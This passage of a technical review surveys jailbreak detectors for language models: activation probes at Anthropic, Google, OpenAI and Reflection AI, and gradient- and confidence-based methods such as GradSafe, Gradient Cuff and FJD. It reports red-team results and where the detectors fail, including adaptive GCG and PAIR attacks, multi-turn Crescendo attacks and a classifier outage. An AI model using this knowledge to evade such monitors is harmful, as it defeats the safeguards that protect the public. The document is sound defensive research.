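Anthropic ran the system on a month of real traffic without acting on its decisions. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries, or about one in 110 of those escalated. The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so the false-positive rate can't be much higher than that. Academic tests commonly use a false-positive rate of 1%, which is 20 times as high. Anthropic estimates that the safeguards would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

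Red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table compares the four systems in the paper.

| System | Computing cost, first system = 100% | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
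|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One exchange guard | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small guard, then larger guard | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and guard | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and well supported. The improvement in robustness is less certain because it is estimated from only one vulnerability. If the last system were as weak as the first, and queries were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. If it were as weak as the third, the chance would be about 48%. Experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and substantial effort, also found universal jailbreaks for the third system that the programme had missed.

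The fall in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop from the 0.38% refusal rate in the 2025 paper. Its rebuilt version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the drop from that baseline is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

### Google's probes and very long prompts

Anthropic cut the exchanges in its probe comparison at 20,000 tokens, but Google's Gemini models accept about a million. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts of that length. Their probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and score only the input.

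Most of the probes were trained on short prompts, then tested on harmful requests hidden among large amounts of ordinary code. A probe that averages over the whole prompt missed 99% of these attacks. As with whole-prompt perplexity, a short request barely changes the average, since 100 tokens make up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt.

An attention probe improves on plain averaging by learning which tokens deserve more weight:

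$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $a_j$ is its learned weight. The sum still covers the whole prompt, and with a million tokens of code even small weights add up. This probe missed 88% of the long attacks.

For further tests, Kramár and colleagues selected the version that computes the same weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. The table shows error rates for several designs and for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a judge.

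| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Machine-rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, whole-prompt average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
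| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The moving-average probe from Anthropic's 2025 study caught nearly all the long attacks, but it also flagged more than one in eight long harmless prompts, because a million-token prompt contains many stretches that could trigger it. It also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Training on long prompts fixes the problem directly, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the hidden states of long prompts don't fit in the accelerators' memory.

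Google also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search about 2,500 probe designs. The best one performed about as well as the ten-token window, with no statistically significant difference. Both AlphaEvolve designs that the researchers examined relied on maximum scores instead of averages, as the researchers' own designs did.

The results in the last column are the most worrying for jailbreak detection. For the attacks in that column, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each harmful request as part of a story. The selected probe missed twice as many of these as the prompted judge did. It also missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 14% for the judge. Kramár and colleagues write that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

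They therefore recommend using both a probe and a language model. The probe alone classifies prompts with very low or very high scores, and the rest go to the language model. This combination missed fewer attacks than Flash alone, while sending Flash fewer than 10% of prompts. One setting had a lower overall error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. Google has since added probes for detecting cyberattack misuse to production versions of Gemini.

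### Probes in other deployed models

OpenAI added probes to its safeguards in July 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes new "activation classifiers" on Sol and Terra, the two larger models in the family. These probes focus on sensitive domains and can interrupt an unsafe answer. According to the news summary *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the system pauses the answer and passes it to a separate reasoning model, which allows or withholds it. Anthropic and Google divide the work in the same way. OpenAI says that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards as a whole block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and acknowledges that they can hinder harmless users. The card's account of these safeguards gives no separate error rates for the probes.

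Reflection AI has published more detail about its own probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026). The probe is a classifier with about 350,000 weights, trained on the hidden states of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model. The probe is recurrent, meaning it carries a running summary of the conversation from token to token. The researchers had a language model divide long sessions into passages and label each one, which produced over a million training labels.

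With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general model prompted as a judge. Part of this gap arises because the same procedure labelled both the training and test data. The probe was trained on a million examples labelled this way, while Kimi K3 was given only a written policy. On isolated requests from another benchmark, all three prompted models in the study did better than the probe at false-positive rates below 10%.

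Alfano and colleagues also replayed jailbreaks that had already succeeded against Beam. The success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when they counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the answer. The attacking system had received no feedback from the probe, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

Their measurements also show that a probe slows the server more than its computation alone would suggest, because the server has to hold back each token until the probe has scored it. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing the model's hardware, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own GPU reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but required five GPUs instead of four. Smaller operators face a further obstacle because most tools for reading hidden states are built for offline research. *Undercurrent*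 (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that runs probes inside vLLM, a widely used serving program.

Any of these detectors can also fail for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. During red-teaming of the first Constitutional Classifiers, a software error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. In August 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reported a larger lapse, in which Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

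Trained detectors also need new data as threats change. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, copying a model's abilities and building advanced AI. Within weeks, a jailbreak of the model prompted US export controls. Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) that Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Alfano and colleagues expect each additional kind of harm to need its own policy, training data and tests, and they hope to develop probes that users can redirect with a written instruction.

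Anthropic already uses a written instruction for one of its other layers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes following each of Claude's answers with a short request to assess the conversation. The server has already stored the computation for the conversation, so the assessment requires little more. On Claude Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of those it rated high priority. Because the assessment comes after the answer, it can't stop that answer, but it helps Anthropic find misuse and improve its other classifiers.

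## Detection from the model's gradients

Gradient-based detectors measure how a model's weights would have to change for it to comply with a prompt, whereas probes use the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. The required change depends on the model's safety training, and measuring it takes very few labelled examples.

### What a gradient is

Training starts from a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the desired output a low probability. If the desired output after prompt $x$ is the word "Sure", the loss is

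$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(\text{"Sure"} \mid x)$$

A model that gives "Sure" a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.1, and one that gives it 2% has a loss of 3.9. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. If raising a weight by 0.001 lowers the loss by 0.002, the weight's entry in the gradient is −2. The backpropagation algorithm computes all the entries in one pass from the last layer to the first.

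In training, the developer then moves every weight a small step in the direction opposite to its entry in the gradient, which makes "Sure" more likely. A detector skips that step, so it can compute a finished model's gradient for any prompt and any chosen reply without changing the weights.

### GradSafe

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) is based on the conjecture that making a safety-trained model comply with a harmful request means undoing some of its safety training, while a harmless request requires no such change. If so, the gradients for different harmful prompts should agree on the weights that matter for safety.

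The method needs only four reference prompts. The two safe ones are requests for a cake recipe and a story about pets, and the two unsafe ones are a request for fake news and a jailbreak template. The first four steps below happen once, and the last one happens for every new prompt.

1. Pair each reference prompt with the reply "Sure" and compute the gradient of the loss.
2. Cut the gradient into the rows and columns of the model's weight matrices. Llama-2-7B has 2,498,560 of these slices.
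3. For each slice, average the gradients of the two unsafe prompts and store the result as the reference.
4. Compare each reference prompt's slice with the stored one, using cosine similarity. Keep the slice if the average for the unsafe prompts exceeds the average for the safe prompts by more than 1.
5. Pair the new prompt with "Sure", compute its gradient, and average the cosine similarities over the slices kept. Flag the prompt if the average is above 0.25.

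The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Length makes no difference. Here is an example with two very short slices:

| | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Cosine 1 | Cosine 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored reference | (2, −1, 2) | (3, 4) | – | – | – |
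| Harmful prompt | (1, −2, 2) | (5, 0) | 8/9 = 0.89 | 15/25 = 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Harmless prompt | (−2, 2, 1) | (4, −3) | −4/9 = −0.44 | 0/25 = 0 | −0.22 |

Only the harmful prompt scores above 0.25.

Some of the agreement in step 4 is automatic, because the stored slice is an average of two gradients. Even two unrelated gradients of equal length would each have a cosine of about 0.71 with their average. The required gap of 1 excludes such slices. Since no cosine exceeds 1, a slice qualifies only if its average cosine with the safe prompts' gradients is negative. On Llama 2, about 200,000 slices (8%) qualify.

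This version, GradSafe-Zero, fits no weights. A second version, GradSafe-Adapt, uses the cosine similarities as inputs to a logistic regression fitted to labelled prompts, which makes it a trained guardrail.

### GradSafe's results on Llama 2

Xie and colleagues use "jailbreak" for any unsafe prompt, so their results mostly concern the detection of harmful requests, with or without a jailbreak wrapper. They tested on ToxicChat and on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which sound dangerous. These are the F1 scores from 2024:

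| Detector | ToxicChat | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 60.4 | 92.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, prompted | 37.3 | 67.2 |
| Llama Guard | 51.7 | 81.9 |
| GradSafe-Zero on Llama-2-7B | 70.7 | 90.0 |

The second and fourth rows both use Llama 2. When asked directly whether prompts were unsafe, the model flagged so many that three quarters of the ToxicChat prompts it flagged were safe. Its gradients separated safe from unsafe prompts far better on the same dataset.

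GradSafe-Zero caught two thirds of the unsafe prompts on ToxicChat and 95% on XSTest. The precision and TPR in the paper imply false-positive rates of about 1.7% and 12.8%, respectively. If one prompt in a thousand were unsafe, about one alarm in 26 would be correct at the ToxicChat rates.

GradSafe-Adapt raised the AUPRC on ToxicChat from 0.755 to 0.816. It matched a Llama Guard fine-tuned on the full training set while using only a fifth of that data.

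In the most informative experiment, GradSafe used Llama 2 without safety training instead of the safety-trained version, and its AUPRC on XSTest fell from 0.936 to 0.574. Random guessing would score 0.44. A perplexity filter's results would barely change with the same swap, so the drop is good evidence that GradSafe measures something the model acquired in safety training. The choice of reply matters for the same reason. "I'm sorry" worked almost as well as "Sure", with an AUPRC of 0.914, but the neutral reply "I" scored only 0.687.

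The choice of unsafe reference prompts also affects the result. When Xie and colleagues drew two at random from a pool of ten, AUPRC averaged 0.911 with a standard deviation of 0.042. Using all ten gave 0.932. Changing the safe references made almost no difference.

### Successors and a test on conversations

*Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) extends GradSafe without adding training. It computes two gradients per prompt, one for "Sure" and one for "Sorry", and flags the prompt only if both match stored references, which come from ten safe and ten unsafe prompts. When it flags a prompt, it writes the first words of a refusal and lets the model continue, which guarantees only how the answer begins.

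The paper reports 52% fewer false positives than GradSafe, but that holds only on XSTest. The reported precision and TPR imply 15 false alarms instead of 32 among the 250 safe prompts, while TPR fell from 95% to 91%. On ToxicChat, false alarms rose from 79 to 129 among 4,717 harmless prompts, and TPR rose from 66.4% to 72.7%. If everything else stayed the same, requiring a second match could only remove alarms, so the increase must come from the new thresholds or references. The paper says the thresholds come from the 20 reference prompts, but the curves it cites for them are from the two test sets, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

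In *SafeQuant*, Padakandla, Babar and colleagues (2025) record only where the largest gradient entries fall in the last five layers, compress that pattern and train a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on it. It did better than GradSafe on several newer attacks, but not on XSTest. Even a version that picked gradient entries at random had an F1 of 76 on ToxicChat, compared with 85 for the largest entries, which suggests that the safety signal is spread widely through the gradient.

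All of these tests used single prompts. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, September 2026) applied GradSafe to whole conversations. It scored the user's messages in windows of one or more turns and kept the highest score. The attacks were 537 conversations in which people had jailbroken a model over several turns, and 149 in which Crescendo, an automated attack that escalates gradually, had succeeded.

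| Attacks | Target model | Harmless conversations | AUROC, one-turn window | AUROC, three-turn window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Llama-3.1-8B | Synthetic | – | 0.98 |
| Human-written | Llama-3.1-8B | WildChat | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Crescendo | Llama-3.1-8B | WildChat | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Human-written | Qwen2.5-7B | WildChat | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The first two rows differ only in the harmless conversations. Gemini wrote the synthetic ones, short, polished chats about subjects such as cooking and travel. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic chats flagged 90.9% of the real ones from WildChat. Some WildChat conversations contain jailbreak templates, and Sheta and colleagues deliberately kept those conversations and counted them as harmless, but a few such cases can't account for a rate that high. Even with the best window and a threshold suited to WildChat, GradSafe caught 51% of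 the human-written attacks at a false-positive rate of 10%.

Longer windows did worse on Llama, probably because harmless turns dilute the signal, just as a long request dilutes the perplexity of a suffix. Crescendo is even harder to detect because its messages are formal and mild, and the harmful content appears mainly in the model's answers, which this detector doesn't process. With a three-turn window, successful attacks scored lower than ordinary conversations.

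The result on Qwen2.5 is close to guessing, even though Sheta and colleagues built new references for that model. Xie and colleagues had expected performance to depend on each model's safety training. Chiniya and colleagues' system caught 92.5% of unsafe XSTest prompts on Qwen3-8B, with a false-positive rate of about 12%, so the problem doesn't extend to every Qwen model. An operator would have to test the method on each new target model before relying on it.

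### Gradient Cuff

GradSafe looks at one hypothetical word. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, use the model's actual answers. They define the refusal loss of a prompt as the probability that the model does not refuse it, and estimate it from $N$ sampled answers:

$$f(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i$$

Here $Y_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ contains a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and 0 otherwise. If three of ten answers are refusals, the refusal loss is 0.7.

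Backpropagation can't compute the gradient of this quantity, because sampling a word and matching a phrase are all-or-nothing steps with no slope. Hu and colleagues estimate it by trial. They add the same random vector to the embedding of every token in the prompt, sample ten more answers and see how the refusal loss changes. With $P$ random vectors $u_i$ and a scale $\mu$ of 0.02, the estimate is

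$$g(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \frac{f(x + \mu u_i) - f(x)}{\mu}\,u_i$$

The published equation omits the factor $1/P$, but the norms reported in the paper are consistent with an equation that includes it. The factor scales every norm equally, so it doesn't affect detection.

The detector then applies two tests:

1. If $f(x)$ is below 0.5, meaning that most of the ten answers are refusals, reject the prompt.
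2. Otherwise, estimate the gradient and flag the prompt if its norm (the length of $g$) is above a threshold $t$.

The operator chooses a false-positive rate and sets $t$ using harmless prompts. Suppose there are 1,000 of them and the chosen rate is 5%. If the first test rejects eight, $t$ has to be high enough that the second rejects at most 42 more.

In practice, the norm measures how much random noise changes the model's willingness to answer. The models in the study have embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so each random vector has a length of about 64, and the ten vectors are almost perpendicular to one another. The norm is then about $320\sqrt{\sum_i \Delta_i^2}$, where $\Delta_i$ is the change in refusal loss caused by vector $i$. For a prompt that the model always answers without noise, this gives:

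| Effect of the ten random vectors | Approximate norm |
|---|---|
| No refusals | 0 |
| One vector causes one refusal in ten answers | 32 |
| Every vector causes three refusals in ten answers | 304 |
| Every vector causes ten refusals in ten answers | 1,012 |

The thresholds were 131 on Vicuna and 429 on Llama 2. The median GCG prompt on Llama 2 had a norm of 1,013, so for at least half of these prompts the noise turned nearly every answer into a refusal.

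Hu and colleagues expect jailbreak prompts to have larger gradient norms because, when they plotted the refusal loss around harmless prompts and GCG prompts, the surface was steeper around the GCG prompts. They did not derive this from theory. A plausible reason is that a jailbreak prompt contains a request the model would normally refuse and depends on its exact form to prevent the refusal. Noise disturbs that form, so the model refuses again, whereas a harmless prompt contains nothing for it to refuse. The embedding-noise detector of May 2026 relies on the same difference.

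Part of the signal may come from chance rather than a steep surface, because each estimate of the refusal loss uses only ten answers. If a model refuses a prompt 30% of the time regardless of the noise added, chance alone produces a norm of around 200, which is above Vicuna's threshold and below Llama 2's. So on Vicuna, the second test would also catch prompts that the model answers inconsistently.

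The 2024 experiments used two models (Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B), 100 harmful requests and six attack methods. The false-positive rate was set to 5% on the validation prompts. A refusal by the target model counts as a detection, so the table also shows results without the gradient test.

| Target model | Tests used | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | First only | 69.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama 2 | Both | 88.3% | 2.2% |
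| Vicuna | First only | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna | Both | 74.3% | 3.4% |

The gradient test added 19 points on Llama 2 and 45 on Vicuna, the weaker model. The researchers measured false positives on only 100 harmless instructions, after removing toxic ones, so the rates are weak evidence of how the test handles borderline requests. Detection on Vicuna also varied by attack, at 89.2% for GCG and 49.2% for AutoDAN.

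Hu and colleagues then let three of the attacks adapt to the detector. GCG and TAP gained little, but detection of PAIR on Vicuna fell from 69.4% to 35.6%. Adapted GCG suffixes had to work both with and without noise, which gave the prompts smaller gradient norms, though most were still well above the threshold.

### Token Highlighter

The same researchers later used gradients to weaken jailbreak prompts instead of detecting them. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Token Highlighter*, compute the loss for the reply "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." and take its gradient with respect to each token's embedding $e_i$:

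$$\text{influence}(i) = \big\|\nabla_{e_i} \log p(\text{affirmative reply} \mid x)\big\|$$

The system takes the quarter of the prompt's tokens that most affect whether the model agrees to help and multiplies their embeddings by 0.5 on Llama 2 or 0.3 on Vicuna. The model then answers the altered prompt.

On Vicuna, this reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 73.0% to 14.2%, compared with 24.3% for Gradient Cuff. Adapting GCG to the defence raised its success rate by about 10 points. In examples of GCG prompts, all the highlighted tokens were in the suffix.

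Token Highlighter weakens a quarter of the tokens in every prompt, so it doesn't flag which prompts are jailbreaks. In harmless prompts, the weakened tokens tend to be punctuation marks or words like "How" and "Please". The highlighting is perhaps more useful to an analyst who wants to know how a prompt works, and IBM's *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector* offers it for this.

### The cost of avoiding training

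The table shows what each method needs in advance and what it adds to the work of answering a harmless prompt.

| Method | Needed in advance | Extra work per harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GradSafe-Zero | 4 reference prompts and a threshold | 1 forward and backward pass |
| GradSafe-Adapt | Reference prompts and labelled training data | 1 forward and backward pass |
| Gradient-Controlled Decoding | 20 reference prompts and 2 thresholds | Gradients for 2 replies |
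| Gradient Cuff | Harmless prompts to set a threshold | 110 sampled answers |
| Token Highlighter | 2 settings | 1 forward and backward pass |

Gradient Cuff needs up to $N(P+1)$ model calls per prompt, where $N$ is the number of answers per version and $P$ is the number of noisy versions. With both set to ten, that is 110 calls, including ten for the original prompt. A prompt that fails the first test needs only those ten, but nearly all harmless prompts go through both tests. Running the calls in parallel saves a lot of time. On Vicuna, 110 times as many calls took about 11 times as long, with the average time per prompt rising from 0.41 to 4.59 seconds. Peak memory rose from 26 to 42 gigabytes. With a smaller budget, adding noisy versions helps more than adding answers per version. Going from 10 calls to 40 raised TPR by 13.7 points with more versions and by 2.6 points with more answers.

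A single backward pass takes far less computation, but still roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. The server also has to keep every layer's intermediate results, which it would normally discard, and for a long prompt these can take up a great deal of memory. Sheta and colleagues' scanner runs one backward pass per user message in a conversation.

Chiniya and colleagues found that their system raised the wait for the first token from 87 to 100 milliseconds on Llama-2-7B and from 101 to 119 on Mixtral, a larger model. These delays are surprisingly small, because computing two extra gradients should take more compute than the original forward pass. An operator would therefore want to repeat the measurement on prompts of realistic length.

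GradSafe also uses more computation than Llama Guard, the trained guard it outperformed in 2024. Llama Guard checks a prompt with one forward pass, while GradSafe, running on the equally large Llama-2-7B, needs the equivalent of three. Fine-tuning Llama Guard went through some 10,500 examples about once, and each example also took the equivalent of about three forward passes. If all the texts are equally long, GradSafe's extra computation exceeds that of the fine-tuning after about 16,000 prompts, which a busy service receives in minutes.

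The gap widens with larger target models, because computing a gradient takes more compute as the target grows, while a guard can stay small and a probe adds almost no compute at any size. The main advantage of gradient-based detection is that it needs less labelled data. That matters most to an operator who has few examples of a new kind of harm, or who checks prompts in small batches. One such batch is the training data that customers upload for fine-tuning, which Xie and colleagues also propose checking this way.

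## Detection from output confidence and entropy

The target model already computes next-token probabilities, so a detector that reads them adds almost no computation. These detectors mostly use the model's predictions of the answer, which depend on whether the model is likely to comply, whereas a perplexity filter uses the model's predictions of the prompt.

### Confidence in the first token

*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proposes Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD). FJD uses first-token confidence, the probability of the most likely first token of the answer. On Llama-2-7B, this probability was usually lower for jailbreak prompts than for harmless ones. The jailbreak prompts came from AutoDAN and from Cipher, an attack that writes the request in code.

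One possible reason is that safety training keeps a refusal fairly likely even when the jailbreak works, so "Sure" and "I'm sorry" are both likely openings. Another is that jailbreak prompts differ from most training text, which makes the model less certain in general. Only the first explanation depends on safety training, and the experiments don't distinguish between them.

If the model firmly refuses a harmful request, it also assigns a high probability to its first token, so FJD would not flag the prompt. That does no harm, because the user still gets a refusal. False alarms are a greater concern, because a harmless request for a poem may have many equally good opening words. The model may then give each one a low probability, and FJD may flag the request.

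### A prepended instruction and a temperature

FJD widens the gap in two ways. It puts a short "affirmative" instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant.", before every prompt, and it divides the model's logits $z_v$ (the numbers that softmax converts into probabilities) by a temperature $T$. The score is

$$c(x) = \max_v \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

and FJD flags the prompt if $c(x)$ is below a threshold.

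The instruction raises confidence more on harmless prompts than on jailbreak prompts. Chen and colleagues argue that a jailbreak prompt takes up so much of the model's attention that the instruction has little effect. The system returns the answer to the extended prompt, so it doesn't need a second run, but every user gets a slightly different answer than the original prompt would have produced. On harmless prompts, the instruction raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 9.4% to 19.6% but lowered the score on another test of answer quality from 0.5 to 0.4. An operator would need to check its effect on their own model.

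A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. It never changes which token is likeliest for a given prompt, but it can change which of two prompts has the higher confidence. The paper illustrates this with a vocabulary of three tokens:

| Logits | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A: [10, 9, 1] | $1/(1+e^{-1}+e^{-9}) = 0.731$ | $1/(1+e^{-0.5}+e^{-4.5}) = 0.618$ |
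| Prompt B: [10, 8, 8] | $1/(1+2e^{-2}) = 0.787$ | $1/(1+2e^{-1}) = 0.576$ |

In prompt A, the top token has one close rival, while in prompt B it has two weaker ones. At $T=1$, the rival in A has 27% of the probability and the two in B have 21% combined. At $T=2$, the shares are 37% and 42%, so the model is now less confident on B than on A. The switch happens at a temperature of about 1.45. Chen and colleagues argue that jailbreak prompts resemble B, with the remaining probability spread over more alternatives, so raising the temperature lowers the model's confidence faster on these prompts.

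The real differences in confidence can be tiny. In one pair of prompts on Llama-2-7B, the jailbreak prompt had a confidence of 0.9999807 and the harmless one 0.9999777. Raising the temperature to 1.25 put them in the right order, with the jailbreak prompt at 0.9998046 and the harmless one at 0.9998197. Neighbouring 16-bit numbers just below 1 are at least 0.0005 apart, so the server would have to compute these probabilities at higher precision to tell them apart.

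FJD fits no weights, but Chen and colleagues chose the temperature for each model using labelled harmless and jailbreak prompts. The best values ranged from 0.35 on Vicuna-13B to 1.98 on Llama-2-13B. Two of the six values were below 1, which sharpens the probabilities instead of flattening them, so the explanation above can't hold for every model. The exact value matters little, at least on Llama-2-7B, where a fifth of the training data gave nearly the same temperature and AUROC.

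### When the signal points the wrong way

The table shows AUROC with and without the instruction. Both versions use a temperature chosen for the model.

| Target model | AutoDAN, no instruction | AutoDAN, FJD | Cipher, no instruction | Cipher, FJD | GCG, no instruction | GCG, FJD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.887 | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.890 | 0.921 | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.956 | 0.973 |
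| Vicuna-7B | 0.171 | 0.796 | 0.797 | 0.863 | 0.030 | 0.725 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.047 | 0.937 | 0.303 | 0.888 | 0.520 | 0.783 |
| Guanaco-7B | 0.708 | 0.895 | 0.491 | 0.830 | 0.964 | 0.952 |
| Guanaco-13B | 0.771 | 0.747 | 0.472 | 0.822 | 0.632 | 0.712 |

On Vicuna-13B, output confidence was higher for an AutoDAN prompt than for a harmless one about 95% of the time, whereas the method relies on it being lower. This is probably because AutoDAN searches for prompts that make a fixed affirmative opening more probable, so a successful search produces a high-confidence first token. Vicuna also refuses less readily than Llama 2, so refusals take less probability away from that opening.

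This reversal is a serious problem when the threshold must be chosen in advance. Calibrating on harmless prompts shows the range of harmless scores, but not whether attacks will fall above or below it. With an AUROC of 0.047, a threshold that flags the least confident 5% of harmless prompts can catch at most 5% of attacks. Flagging high confidence instead would give an AUROC of 0.953, slightly better than FJD, but the operator would need labelled attacks to know which direction to flag.

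Even with labelled attacks to help decide whether to flag high or low confidence, the right choice for one attack family may be wrong for another. On Vicuna-7B without the instruction, confidence was unusually high for AutoDAN and GCG and unusually low for Cipher. An operator could flag both extremes, but would then have to divide the acceptable false alarms between them.

Adding the instruction restored the expected direction in every case in the table. On Vicuna-7B under AutoDAN, it raised AUROC from 0.162 to 0.786, while changing the temperature alone raised it only to 0.171. The name "affirmative instruction" may not explain why this works. On Llama-2-7B under AutoDAN, "Let's think step by step." gave an AUROC of 0.961, about as high as the best safety-related instruction, even though it affirms nothing about the model. Without a settled explanation, an operator can't be confident that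 an instruction will restore the expected direction on a new model.

FJD had a higher AUROC than GradSafe against AutoDAN on all six models, but the difference was less than 0.02 on four of them. Perplexity did better than FJD against GCG on the Vicuna and Guanaco models. AUROC doesn't show how often a detector raises false alarms at a given threshold. At the reported threshold for AutoDAN on Llama-2-7B, FJD caught 93.3% of attacks and flagged 12.9% of harmless prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, about one alarm in 140 would be correct. The harmless prompts came from ordinary conversation, reasoning and language-understanding datasets, so harmless questions that sound dangerous might cause more false alarms.

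FJD's clearest advantage is its low overhead. A batch of harmless prompts took 394 seconds without a detector and 396 with FJD. It also works through an API that returns token probabilities. On GPT-3.5, its AUROC was about 0.95 against attacks created using open models. But an attacker with full access to the model and detector can defeat it. A version of GCG adapted to FJD reduced its AUROC on Vicuna-7B to 0.476, while similar attacks built on other models left the AUROC at about 0.9.

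### Learning the instruction

Chen and colleagues also present FJD-LI, which replaces the written instruction with a short series of learned embeddings that don't correspond to particular words. Training adjusts the embeddings so that the target model puts nearly all the probability on one first token for harmless prompts and spreads it evenly over the vocabulary for jailbreak prompts. The target model's weights stay fixed, but FJD-LI is still a trained guardrail because it fits the embeddings to labelled examples.

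The training set contained GCG and AutoDAN prompts. On Vicuna-7B, AUROC rose most for these two families:

| Attack | In the training set | FJD | FJD-LI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes | 0.725 | 0.989 |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 0.796 | 0.997 |
| Cipher | No | 0.863 | 0.931 |
| Hand-written | No | 0.799 | 0.858 |

The smaller gains on Cipher and hand-written prompts suggest that the learned instruction captures something the attack families share. Much of the larger gain on GCG and AutoDAN probably comes from having examples of those attacks, so the near-perfect scores are not evidence for the untrained version.

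### Single-Pass Detection

A trained classifier can learn which direction to use. In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a support vector machine on the negative log probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions of the answer, 250 values in total. The server has to hold back the first five tokens, which is the main delay.

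On Vicuna-13B, Single-Pass Detection caught 95.8% of AutoDAN prompts, even though first-token confidence shifted opposite to the expected direction for that model and attack. It also flagged 12.5% of the harmless instructions in AlpacaEval. It did much better on Llama-2-7B, where it caught over 99% of GCG and AutoDAN prompts and flagged at most 0.25% of either of the two harmless sets. Every attack in the test set had already succeeded against its target model, so the detection rates don't include prompts that the model would have refused.

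However, the classifier learned patterns specific to the attacks it had seen. These are detection rates on Vicuna-13B:

| Test attack | Trained on GCG only | Trained on AutoDAN only | Trained on PAIR only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.0% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| AutoDAN | 0.0% | 98.5% | 13.3% |
| PAIR | 5.3% | 0.0% | 82.7% |
| PAP | 36.0% | 2.5% | 84.0% |

PAP, like PAIR, uses a language model to rewrite the request, which probably explains why training on PAIR also helps detect PAP. Candogan and colleagues conclude that the training set needs examples of each broad type of attack, but not of each method. They consider this a minor drawback because retraining takes only seconds, although someone must first notice and label the new attacks.

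The detector can also wrongly flag harmless prompts that differ from its training data. The Vicuna version flagged 67.6% of prompts from a coding dataset it had not been trained on, and 8.6% after training on 200 examples from that dataset. The Llama 2 version flagged only 0.2% even without those examples.

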